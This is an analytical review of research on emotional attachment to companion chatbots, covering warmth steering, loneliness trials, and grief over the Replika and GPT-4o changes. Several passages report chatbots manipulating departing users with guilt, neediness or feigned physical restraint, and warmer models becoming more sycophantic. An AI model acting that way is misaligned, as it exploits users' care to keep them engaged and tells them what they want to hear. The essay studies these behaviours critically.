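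During the week-long trial, 16 of the 17 participants experienced the character as alive despite knowing what it was, and did not try to settle the contradiction. One felt guilty about leaving her soft toy alone on the bed and told herself it was just an object. Then she read in its diary that "she didn't come find me today". Another decided the character lived in a different dimension. This looks more like Walton's make-believe than a mistake, although the guilt came without any decision to play.

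### It answers, remembers, agrees and asks for care

A chatbot writes its own half of the conversation, whereas Chuck had to imagine Wilson's half and a child has to make up what her rabbit replies. People who aren't good at pretending can therefore have this kind of companion too, and it can surprise them. In the Deco trial, people opened the character's diary an average of 41 times and sent the character an average of 24 messages. They opened the diary more often because they wanted to find out what the character had been doing.

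A chatbot can also remember what a person tells it and bring it up later, for example by asking how an interview went. A dog remembers its owner but can't do this, and a cherished object's history is known only to its owner. One participant said of her chatbot companion's diary that the relationship was "no longer only inside my head".

A companion chatbot can agree with its user, which most of the things in earlier sections could not do. If a woman complains about her sister, her pet won't judge her, but a chatbot can also tell her that her sister was unreasonable. De Freitas counts this validation among the qualities that make chatbots stronger attachment figures than pets, and in one respect stronger than people, because friends sometimes disagree with her.

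The Tamagotchi beeped for food in 1996, but a chatbot can ask for care in words, mention details about the user and say that it will be lonely without her. De Freitas thinks this involves two systems at once. A user who wants to stop would have to give up a source of comfort and also abandon someone who seems to need her. He predicts that such appeals will work best on people who are already attached, and that users who feel responsible for a chatbot will have less care left for other people. Neither prediction has much evidence yet.

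One of Deco's users shows how people might come to look after a chatbot without anyone intending it. When she told her companion that she felt dizzy, its mood sank, and she spent the rest of the conversation trying to cheer it up. Afterwards she kept bad news to herself so as not to upset it. She was the only one of the 17 users who described the companion as alive without qualification.

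## What in a chatbot's behaviour strengthens attachment?

Companies decide how warmly a chatbot talks, whether it claims to have feelings and how it replies when a user says goodbye. Surveys of users can't show how much these choices affect attachment, because people looking for a companion choose different chatbots from people who want help with a spreadsheet. Researchers have to vary the chatbot's behaviour and randomly assign people to the different versions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind with more than 3,500 people in the UK.

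### How to make a chatbot warmer

Kirk and colleagues changed a behaviour they call relationship-seeking in Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that Meta lets people download and alter. The behaviour includes joking, showing emotion, claiming to have had experiences, gradually revealing personal details and expressing an interest in the relationship.

The model turns each word or part of a word in a conversation into a long list of numbers, which then passes through a series of layers. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length that researchers add to these numbers at one layer. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on about 16,000 examples, each pairing a warm reply with a distant one. They adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and subtracting it made the distant ones more likely. The altered model replaces its own numbers at that layer, *h*, with *h* +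 λ*v*, where *v* is the vector and λ is its strength. The researchers set λ to 1 for the warmest version in the trial, −1 for the coldest, 0 for the unaltered model, and 0.5 and −0.5 for two versions in between.

Giving the model a written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler, but users can undo such an instruction by asking the chatbot to behave differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while a strongly steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

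Versions steered to be warmer also scored higher on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. People who grew attached to a warm version may therefore have been responding partly to how often it agreed with them.

### Four weeks of conversations

In the main study, 2,026 adults who resembled the UK population in age, gender and race talked to one version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered more questions a month later. In both studies, the researchers randomly chose which version each person got, whether they discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on earlier conversations.

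The table shows how far the average for the two warm versions exceeded the average for the two cold ones in the four-week study. All scales run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| The chatbot is more like a friend than a tool | 14.5 |
| AI assistants seem conscious | 11.0 |
| Perceived understanding | 10.3 |
| Likeable | 7.4 |
| Separation distress | 6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 5.8 |
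| Engaging | 5.4 |
| AI assistants really are conscious or have feelings | 4.9 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | 2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 |
| Helpful | 0.2 (not significant) |

Separation distress here means agreement with one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Perceived understanding combines feeling connected to the chatbot, feeling understood and thinking that it was aware of one's thoughts and feelings. The differences are moderate, and they are between warm versions and deliberately cold ones, so a company that made an ordinary chatbot a little friendlier would see a smaller effect.

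Attachment was strongest at λ = 0.5 and weaker at λ = 1, so more warmth did not always strengthen it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the uncanny valley, the idea that robots put people off when they look almost but not quite human. They also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking increased over that time. The typical model from 2025 behaved like Llama with λ at about 0.27, not far below the 0.5 that produced the most attachment.

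Memory mattered much less than warmth. Participants noticed whether the chatbot remembered them, rating its memory at 84 when it did and 33 when it did not. But remembering had no effect on how much they liked it and little effect on most other measures. Warm versions without any memory seemed more personal than cold ones. This is surprising, because shared history seems to matter so much with teddy bears and was part of the appeal of Deco's animated toys. Perhaps twenty short conversations don't create much shared history.

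The trial also provides experimental evidence on mind perception, which surveys of Replika users could not. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the chatbot's behaviour must have caused people to see it as more of a friend and to think AI systems more conscious. By contrast, a single conversation with a warm version made no difference to whether people believed a month later that AI systems really are conscious. The trial doesn't show that people felt sad at parting because they saw a mind in the chatbot, since warmth could have produced both responses separately.

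### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (being motivated to seek it out). The two usually go together, but they can separate in addiction, as when a smoker craves a cigarette but hardly enjoys it.

Kirk and colleagues think something similar but milder happened in their trial. After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and become fonder of the cold ones. Over the same month, separation distress rose by about two points a week on average, and faster with warmer versions.

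Human relationships also lose their novelty as they deepen, so this pattern alone needn't be a bad sign. But people in a good friendship tend to feel better understood over time, and these participants felt less understood.

The evidence that people wanted the chatbot more is weaker than the evidence that they liked it less. Most of the rise in separation distress came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. Someone who is equally attached every week may be sadder about a last conversation than about a break until Monday. Participants were also paid to talk to the chatbot every weekday, so the trial can't show how often they would have come back by choice. Anna Gausen of the UK AI Security Institute said of the trial that people "actually sought more AI companionship even as they were enjoying it less" (Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*).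 But the researchers measured how likely people said they were to seek it. Guingrich and Graziano's study did record what people did afterwards, and most Replika users stopped using it.

Kirk and colleagues also measured behaviour, by letting participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end. Forty-four per cent did so, and their separation distress averaged 66, against 36 for those who didn't. People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one conversation, although they had not been randomly assigned to the two studies. But on average, people with warm versions were no more likely to say goodbye than those with cold ones. Many said goodbye even to the coldest version, and 16% of those who did felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. Saying goodbye may therefore reflect politeness as well as attachment.

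The researchers also looked at how each person's answers changed over the month. The largest group, 45% of participants, came to like the chatbot more and want it more. Another 23% came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this second pattern. The number falls to 11 when people who discuss personal matters with a warm version are compared with people who discuss policy with a cold one. The estimate for warmth alone rests on a one-tailed test (*p* = 0.025) and would be borderline with a two-tailed one. "Dependency" is also a strong word for enjoying a ten-minute chat slightly less each week and being slightly sadder when it ends.

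A month with a warm version of the chatbot did not measurably improve people's wellbeing compared with a cold one. On a measure of emotional health that combined questions on wellbeing, anxiety and depression, the average difference was zero, with a confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. That rules out all but a very small average effect. People felt a little better (2.5 points) straight after talking to a warm version, but this benefit shrank over the month. Those who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, which is too little for most people to notice.

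Developers commonly adjust chatbots to produce the replies that people prefer in short exchanges, but in the trial, warmth appealed most at the start. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a company that relied only on first impressions would make its chatbot warmer than people would choose after a month.

### The style adolescents prefer

Adults in the trial knew they were testing a chatbot and probably had other people to talk to. Warm chatbots raise more concern for adolescents, who are particularly sensitive to rejection by peers. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15 two written conversations in which a chatbot advised a student whose group had ignored their ideas for a school project.

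In the relational version, the chatbot said it cared, was proud of the student and had "got your back no matter what happens". In the transparent version, it mentioned that AI doesn't experience feelings, referred to what many students go through and cited research on teamwork. Both versions encouraged the student to speak to the group.

Of the adolescents who expressed a preference or liked both equally, 67% preferred the relational chatbot and 14% the transparent one. Parents choosing for their children also favoured the relational chatbot, but less strongly (53% against 29%). On a scale from 1 to 5, adolescents rated the relational chatbot as emotionally closer (3.62 against 2.83), more humanlike (4.03 against 3.30) and more trustworthy (3.95 against 3.64).

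Adolescents rated the relational chatbot 4.29 for helpfulness and the transparent one 3.88, a larger gap than the one for trust. In Kim and colleagues' analysis the helpfulness gap was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but that isn't evidence that there was none. The ratings therefore don't really support their conclusion that adolescents found the two equally helpful, which would mean that removing the intimacy would not make a chatbot less useful.

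Adolescents who preferred the relational chatbot had worse family relationships, according to their parents, and reported more anxiety than those who preferred the transparent one. Both differences were at least half a standard deviation. The evidence that they were more socially isolated was weaker. As with gadgets, anxiety seems to predict attraction to a humanlike machine better than loneliness does. However, the adolescents only read someone else's conversation, and a child who likes a chatbot that promises always to be there may tire of it after three weeks of use.

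### What chatbots reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11% to 23% of conversations on three chatbots, and more often in longer ones. A company can tell from a farewell that a user is about to leave, and if it sells advertising or subscriptions, it has a reason to delay the user.

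The researchers had a language model play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. They did this 200 times on each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye used what the researchers call emotional manipulation. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 27% on Character.ai and 14% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never used it.

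The most common manipulative reply was a complaint that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth of the manipulative replies suggested that the chatbot would suffer if the user left, and 13% described it physically holding the user back. Some of these replies may not reflect company policy. The researchers chose popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, and Character.ai's characters are created by users. Someone who writes a jealous boyfriend presumably expects him to object when she leaves. Replika's maker has less of an excuse, because the app offers a single companion.

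De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, said goodbye and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave or keep talking for up to ten minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 other people read one of these replies and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

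| Jessie's reply | Seconds before leaving | Further messages sent | Would stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Says it is too soon to leave | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All the manipulative replies made people take longer to leave. Manipulation may not explain the whole delay, because the neutral reply in the first experiment was a goodbye, while the manipulative ones left the conversation unfinished. A neutral reply that ended with an ordinary question would have been a fairer comparison. Three-quarters of those who wrote back to a manipulative reply repeated that they were leaving.

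### Caring for a chatbot that says it needs you

De Freitas argues that needy replies exploit the caregiving system. When a chatbot says "I exist solely for you", it implies that it would be hurt if the user left, and the easiest way to comfort it is to keep talking.

Some of Jessie's users responded like this. After repeated pleas, one reassured her that she had been more than enough and told her to take care of herself. About a fifth of those who replied to the needy message pushed back, including one who wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol", but just over half replied politely.

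The experiment gives the caregiving explanation little support. Of the five messages, the needy one delayed people least, and a statistical analysis found no sign that guilt explained why anyone stayed. People stayed to hear Jessie's "one more thing" out of curiosity, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent to the pushier versions.

De Freitas and colleagues had doubted that guilt would matter, because people mostly feel it towards those they are close to, and these participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. They found that talking for 15 minutes beforehand rather than 5 made no difference, but they tested this only with the message that aroused curiosity. Nobody has yet tried the needy message on people who have been attached to a companion for months, though De Freitas expects it to work best on them.

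Replika users' online posts suggest he may be right about them. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, cite reports of users who felt guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting it or leaving it idle. They also quote a man who knew his Replika was a program but did not want her to "curl up in a ball in the corner of her virtual space forever" if he could no longer talk to her. People who post such things are unlikely to be typical users, but the concern they describe is much closer to caregiving than anything Jessie's users said.

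Knox and colleagues suggest giving these relationships a happier ending. Some Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved away, so the owner lost the pet without failing it. A companion chatbot could similarly leave for a life of its own, though that would also make it seem more like a person.

### Do reminders that a chatbot isn't human help?

If seeing a mind in a chatbot strengthens the bond, reminding people that it has none might weaken it. In Mourey and colleagues' experiments, reminding people that a product was not alive reduced the comfort they took from it. The lower closeness ratings for Kim and colleagues' transparent chatbot also fit this idea. But that chatbot was less warm in every other way too, so its talk of research and other students may have bothered the adolescents more than its remark about having no feelings.

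Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment in which people revealed more about themselves and felt more supported when they believed the chatbot was a person. So it matters to people whether they are talking to a machine, but this finding concerns people who would otherwise have been deceived. Replika users have known from the start that they are talking to a machine, so telling them again gives them no new information.

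In an opinion paper from February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding users a chatbot isn't human may not help them. In UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Laestadius calls it a mistake to assume that compulsory reminders will do much for users "who knowingly seek out a chatbot for conversation". Both researchers also warn that reminders could increase the distress of people who are already isolated. Someone who turns to a chatbot because he has nobody else may be reminded of that when he is told it isn't human.

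There is other evidence that knowing the facts doesn't prevent a bond. Everyone in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew they were talking to AI, and many were still sad to stop. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) compares the impression of a mind behind fluent text to seeing a face in a cloud. People can still see the face when they know they are looking at a cloud.

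The claim that reminders do harm has less support. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarizes a post by an isolated user who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion. After an update, the companion became less warm and started to distance itself. The user felt rejected and manipulated, grieved, and stopped using it, though they knew throughout that it wasn't human. This is one person's account, and the change in how the companion treated them apparently caused the hurt. A notice from the company at the top of the screen might not have had that effect.

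Who delivers the message could matter, because a label gives the user a fact about the product, while a companion that breaks off an intimate conversation to say it feels nothing may seem to be rejecting her. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo don't want to abandon reminders altogether. They want researchers to study how reminders affect emotional dependence and which wording works best (Michigan State University, 2026). The evidence so far justifies telling people once that a chatbot is a machine, but it doesn't show that repeating this weakens their attachment.

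### What developers and lawmakers ask for

OpenAI and Anthropic publish documents that describe how their chatbots should behave. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec on respecting users' ties to the real world, which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant. The constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 says Claude can give emotional support but should show that it cares about the person having other support. It also says Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, because people return to such a friend for the good the friendship does them and not out of compulsion. Both documents are mainly about the risk of the chatbot replacing other people, and Anthropic's point about compulsion is close to the distinction between liking and wanting. Neither document covers companion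 apps that other companies build on their own models.

The California Legislature passed *CA SB243*, the state's first law on companion chatbots, in 2025. It requires operators to tell users that they are talking to AI if they might otherwise think it was a person, which addresses the impression of a human mind. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose this even when the user is unlikely to be misled. It must also remind the minor, at least every three hours of continuous use, to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human. The break is aimed at proximity maintenance, the wish to stay close to an attachment figure.

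An earlier version of the bill dealt more directly with the caregiving system. It would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent strategies that manipulate users emotionally to keep them engaged, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed further bills to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

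China's rules, which took effect in July 2026 and led to the deletion of companions such as Ai Rui, go further. They apply to services that offer sustained, humanlike emotional interaction. According to the law and policy site Just Security, providers may not indulge users so much that they become emotionally dependent or their real relationships suffer. This rule targets the validation that De Freitas lists among a chatbot's attractions, and the sycophancy that increased with warmth in Kirk and colleagues' model. A ban on emotional manipulation covers appeals to guilt, but only when these push users into decisions against their own interests. Providers may not offer minors virtual partners or relatives, which prevents the chatbot from becoming an attachment figure in those roles. Providers must also tell all users that they are talking to AI and remind them to take a break after two hours.

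The rules about time would not have covered most of the behaviour in these studies. Kirk and colleagues' participants talked for at most ten minutes a day, too little to trigger a break reminder in either place, and the companion apps produced manipulative replies after only four exchanges. A ban on manipulation targets this behaviour more directly, but the most effective reply in the experiments is also the hardest to prohibit. When Jessie hinted that she had one more thing to say, people stayed over a minute longer than after a plain goodbye, and they were no more inclined to give up the app.

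## Do chatbots relieve loneliness, and what happens when they change?

People tend to feel less lonely right after talking to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes. It is much less clear that weeks or months of such conversations make them less lonely in general. Users who become attached may also suffer a loss when the company changes the chatbot.

### Fifteen minutes of company

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) asked each person to spend 15 minutes either chatting with an AI companion, chatting with another participant, watching YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with the AI companion but believed it was a person. Everyone rated their loneliness on a 100-point scale before and afterwards.

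| Activity | People | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| AI companion, believed to be a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

Loneliness fell by about seven points both with the chatbot and with a human stranger. The researchers call the two "on par", but with about 50 people in each group they could have missed a sizeable difference. A stranger paid to type for 15 minutes is also a poor substitute for a friend. The experiment doesn't establish that a chatbot helps more than YouTube either. The researchers tested the change within each group, and although the drop after YouTube narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.064), that doesn't show it was smaller than the drop after the chatbot.

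In a longer experiment, 314 people chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes a day for a week, while 362 others only reported each day how lonely they felt. Average loneliness fell from 36.6 before a chat to 30.7 after it. The drop was largest on the first day and about the same size on each later day. Loneliness also fell gradually over the week, but at least as quickly among those who didn't chat. The relief therefore seems to have worn off by the next day, and De Freitas later described it as "acute rather than durable".

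The researchers think the companion helped mainly by making people feel heard. To test this, they gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots built on the same language model. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and by 2.1 with a formal assistant. It did not fall with a bot that could help only with arithmetic, grammar and converting units. People felt far more heard by the companion (71 out of 100) than by the assistant (25) or the limited bot (12). In a statistical analysis, feeling heard explained more of the difference in loneliness than how competent people thought the chatbot was.

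After the conversation, people rated how heard they had felt, so those who came away happier may simply have judged the chatbot more kindly. One of the statements they rated was "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". Agreeing with it comes close to attributing a mind to the chatbot, though a person could mean only that the replies were fitting.

### A classmate or a chatbot

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which Ruo-Ning Li, Dunigan Folk, Elizabeth Dunn and others randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily tasks. Some texted another new student, some chatted with a supportive chatbot called Sam, and some wrote one sentence in a journal.

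Only the students who texted a person were significantly less lonely at the end. Their loneliness fell by about 9%, compared with about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* (2026). The journal group was a useful comparison because any small daily routine might have made students feel a little better.

Chatting with Sam did leave students in a less negative mood than writing in the journal, which fits the experiments on short-term relief. But the researchers measured loneliness with the UCLA scale, which covers people's relationships more generally, and a pleasant chat doesn't necessarily change those.

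Sam's replies expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, so a lack of sympathetic replies can't explain the result. Li suggests that students need to give support as well as receive it, and they expressed less empathy to Sam than to each other. This fits the evidence that people grow fond of Roombas and Tamagotchis by looking after them. However, the researchers had designed Sam only to provide support. A chatbot that also seemed to need support might do better, though it would also resemble the companions that use guilt to keep people talking.

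A simpler explanation is that a classmate can become a friend. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) reports that a third of the students in the human group exchanged contact details at the end. They had also met their partners briefly in the laboratory before texting. De Freitas adds that it is unclear whether the chatbot, Sam, remembered earlier conversations. That seems a weaker objection, since memory made little difference in Kirk and colleagues' trial of warm and cold chatbots.

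Most of the students were not very lonely to begin with, and a university is full of possible friends. Dunn suggests that AI companions could be more valuable to isolated people, such as some older adults. But Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among users with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. These users may seek support because they already feel bad, so this finding doesn't show whether the companion helps them.

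Other trials had similar results. Guingrich and Graziano found no significant effect of Replika on loneliness, and Kirk and colleagues found no benefit to wellbeing from a warm chatbot. De Freitas cites the main exception, a six-week trial in which students who used a wellness chatbot became less lonely than students who received nothing. It is easier for a chatbot to outperform nothing than a journal or a game, because people who receive nothing have no reason to expect an improvement.

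### Do heavy users become lonelier?

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked, which made nine groups.

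Over the month, participants became slightly less lonely but socialized slightly less. The trial can't show that ChatGPT caused either change, because every group used it. The researchers mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

People in the trial who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less and were more emotionally dependent on it. This is the trial's best-known result, but participants chose how long to talk, so it doesn't show that longer use caused these outcomes. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but doesn't account for later events. A breakup in the second week, for example, could have made someone lonelier and also led them to talk to ChatGPT more.

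The random assignment provides weaker evidence about loneliness than early reports suggested. In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used voice to talk with the chatbot were slightly less lonely than those who typed, though the difference shrank with heavier use. But in an abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the experimental conditions, so it seems best not to rely on the apparent benefit of voice.

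In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over a year to test whether loneliness came before chatbot use or after it. People who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that.

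The evidence that loneliness leads to chatbot use is more consistent than the evidence that chatbot use leads to loneliness. When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection instead of a single question about isolation, less connected people still went on to use chatbots more, but greater use no longer predicted a loss of connection. The single question may be more sensitive to small changes, or its result may be due to chance. Folk told 404 Media that the effects in both directions were small, and warned against calling them a "spiral" because other changes in people's lives could affect both loneliness and chatbot use.

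This study was observational and had no control group, although many of its participants did not use chatbots socially. Only 26% to 30% did at any one time (Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Fewer than half of the participants completed all four surveys. Folk and Dunn also counted asking for advice on life decisions as social use. A person who asks ChatGPT whether to accept a job in another city may feel more isolated four months later because she took the job. They adjusted for moves and other major events, but not every such change is easy to record.

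### A year before and a year after Replika

A study led by Aalto University in Finland analysed the Reddit posts of nearly 2,000 Replika users, who had chosen a companion for themselves. According to *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* (2026), a news item from the Finnish research institute HIIT, the researchers compared each person's language in the year before they first mentioned the app with their language in the year after, and compared these changes with those of similar people.

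After mentioning Replika, users wrote more about relationships, but their posts also contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts. The news item's description of the work as one of the first causal studies of its kind is too strong, because the 18 users interviewed often said they had turned to a companion during a period of loneliness or grief, or after a relationship broke down. Matching people on their earlier posts can't fully account for this, because two people may write similarly until one gets divorced, downloads Replika and starts to write about being alone.

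The interviews suggest how a companion chatbot could make people lonelier. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, argues that unfailing support from a machine makes human relationships seem harder by comparison, and that "over time, people stop reaching out". But some users practised difficult conversations with the chatbot before having them with people, such as a supervisor at work.

Many Replika users are lonely when they start. De Freitas cites a survey of 1,006 students who used the app, 90% of whom were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. Thirty said, without being asked, that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These reports can't show what would have happened without the app, but they are a reason not to assume that taking the companion away would leave a lonely person better off.

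### Early signs of problematic use

Loneliness may lead people to try a chatbot but not determine who later has trouble controlling their use. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) studied AI use that people find hard to control and that interferes with the rest of their lives. They surveyed 114 people a year after Chandra and colleagues' five-week study of emotional conversations with chatbots. That earlier study also included a group who used AI as they normally would.

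A year later, the group that had five weeks of emotional conversations did not reliably differ from the other group in loneliness or problematic use. However, a study of 114 people could miss a modest lasting effect.

People's loneliness at the start of the original study had almost no correlation with problematic use 14 months later (0.03), but their loneliness at the time of the later survey was correlated with it (0.29). Problematic use may have made people lonelier, or a difficult year may have led to both. The results give little support to the idea that problematic users are simply those who were lonely from the start, but the sample is too small to rule out a weak correlation of about 0.2 between initial loneliness and later problematic use.

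People's reasons for using AI predicted problematic use much better than loneliness did. Those who reported using it for company were more likely to report problematic use a year later (a correlation of 0.51), and the link was somewhat weaker for escape, entertainment and practical help. Wanting company was also a better predictor than loneliness in Guingrich and Graziano's trial.

Suh and colleagues argue that the real warning sign is a drift towards using AI to manage feelings, and they found such use even among people who had mainly wanted practical help. But they measured emotional use only in the later survey, so they could not observe a drift. The strong correlation (0.69) between their measures of emotional use and problematic use is also unsurprising, because the two questionnaires overlap. The first measures whether people use AI to manage their feelings, and the second counts turning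 to AI to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of problematic use.

Problematic use was rare in this group; only seven people scored above the midpoint of the scale. Those who dropped out were more likely to have had a mental health condition than those who stayed (74% versus 47%), so the study may have lost some of the people most at risk.

### When the companion changes

In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could see sexual content. The company responded by removing erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report that companions that had been flirting with their users began replying "let's change the subject", that users wrote of heartbreak and rejection, and that Reddit moderators posted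 links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, the company let users who had joined before February get their original companions back.

According to De Freitas's summary, *Mourning the Loss of AI Companions*, a 2026 paper by the same researchers, compares reactions to this change to Replika with reactions to OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Both changes led to a backlash on Reddit, but Replika users' posts contained more sadness, more signs of poor mental health and more claims that the companion was entirely gone. In both groups, users who described the chatbot as an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to want the old version back.

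This fits the idea that people grieve more for a companion than for an assistant, but the two changes also differed. Replika users lost something they had paid for and felt rejected in the middle of intimate conversations, while ChatGPT users got a new model with a different manner. Even people with equally strong bonds might have taken the Replika change harder.

The same research found that Replika users feel closer to their companion than to their friends. In the earlier version of the paper, 101 users rated eight relationships, including those with a colleague, a close friend and a favourite brand. One question was whether they could count on each "when things go wrong". The researchers recruited them through Reddit forums about Replika, so these users were probably more committed than most.

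In another study, Replika users imagined losing their companion, a pet, or a favourite app, brand, car, voice assistant or game character. They expected to mourn the companion more than anything else on the list except the pet. They did not expect its loss to disappoint them noticeably more than the others, so the mourning seems to be more than annoyance at a product that has got worse. But the list contained no people, and the users were predicting their feelings. People in De Freitas and colleagues' loneliness experiments misjudged how they would feel after just 15 minutes with a chatbot.

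A change in a companion's personality can feel like a death even when the app still works and the companion may still know its user's name. De Freitas and colleagues draw on research in which people judge whether someone is still the same person more by their moral character and personality than by their memories. A companion that remembers every conversation but has turned cold may therefore seem like a stranger. One ChatGPT user quoted in *"Death" of a Chatbot* reasoned that a newer model would inherit the memories of an "AI family" but that its members "wouldn't be the same beings". Children who wanted their original toy back from the copying machine seem to have objected to replacements for a similar reason.

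### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, OpenAI cut off most users' access to the older model, and thousands of people protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* (2026) describes an analysis by Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University. Lai examined 1,482 English-language posts that 381 accounts published on X over nine days.

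About 27% of the posts showed signs of an emotional attachment. Some users had given the model a name, such as Rui, and one told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Another 13% or so described a practical dependence, such as having made GPT-4o part of how they worked. The posts were part of a protest, so these figures don't measure how common either reaction was among ChatGPT users. A few people may also have written many of the posts, since there were about four per account on average.

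Users also objected to having no choice. About half of the posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed" demanded rights of some kind, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. Grief and attachment were about equally common however much of this language a post used. So a lack of choice seems to have affected what people demanded more than how sad they were, though Lai treats the result as only suggestive because few posts used such language.

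OpenAI made GPT-4o available again, then scheduled its final retirement for 13 February 2026. These users needed continued access to the old model to keep the companion they knew, because OpenAI could not have trained a new model with the same character. According to The Decoder, an OpenAI developer explained that random factors change a model's personality in every training run.

### Less painful endings

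Lai recommends that companies plan for the end of a model, for example by keeping the old version available or letting users carry parts of the relationship into a new one. De Freitas and colleagues propose something similar, based on Replika's decision to let existing users restore their companions. If people mourn because they think the original companion is gone, restoring it should remove the reason for their grief.

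*"Death" of a Chatbot*, which draws on a close reading of about 800 posts from five online communities, gives a reason to be careful about partial restoration. People who thought the loss was reversible often tried repeatedly to undo it. They pasted old conversations into new models, looked for ways around restrictions or tried to move the companion's "essence" to another service. One user kept trying despite knowing that "she will glitch, and die again". Grief researchers use the term ambiguous loss for cases like this, in which a person can't tell whether someone is really gone.

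These proposals conflict only in part. Bringing back the original model spares users the months they may otherwise spend adjusting a new model that was given a summary of the old companion's character, at least until the company retires the original again. If a company can't keep the original running, giving users a clear end date and a chance to say goodbye may be kinder than offering an imitation.

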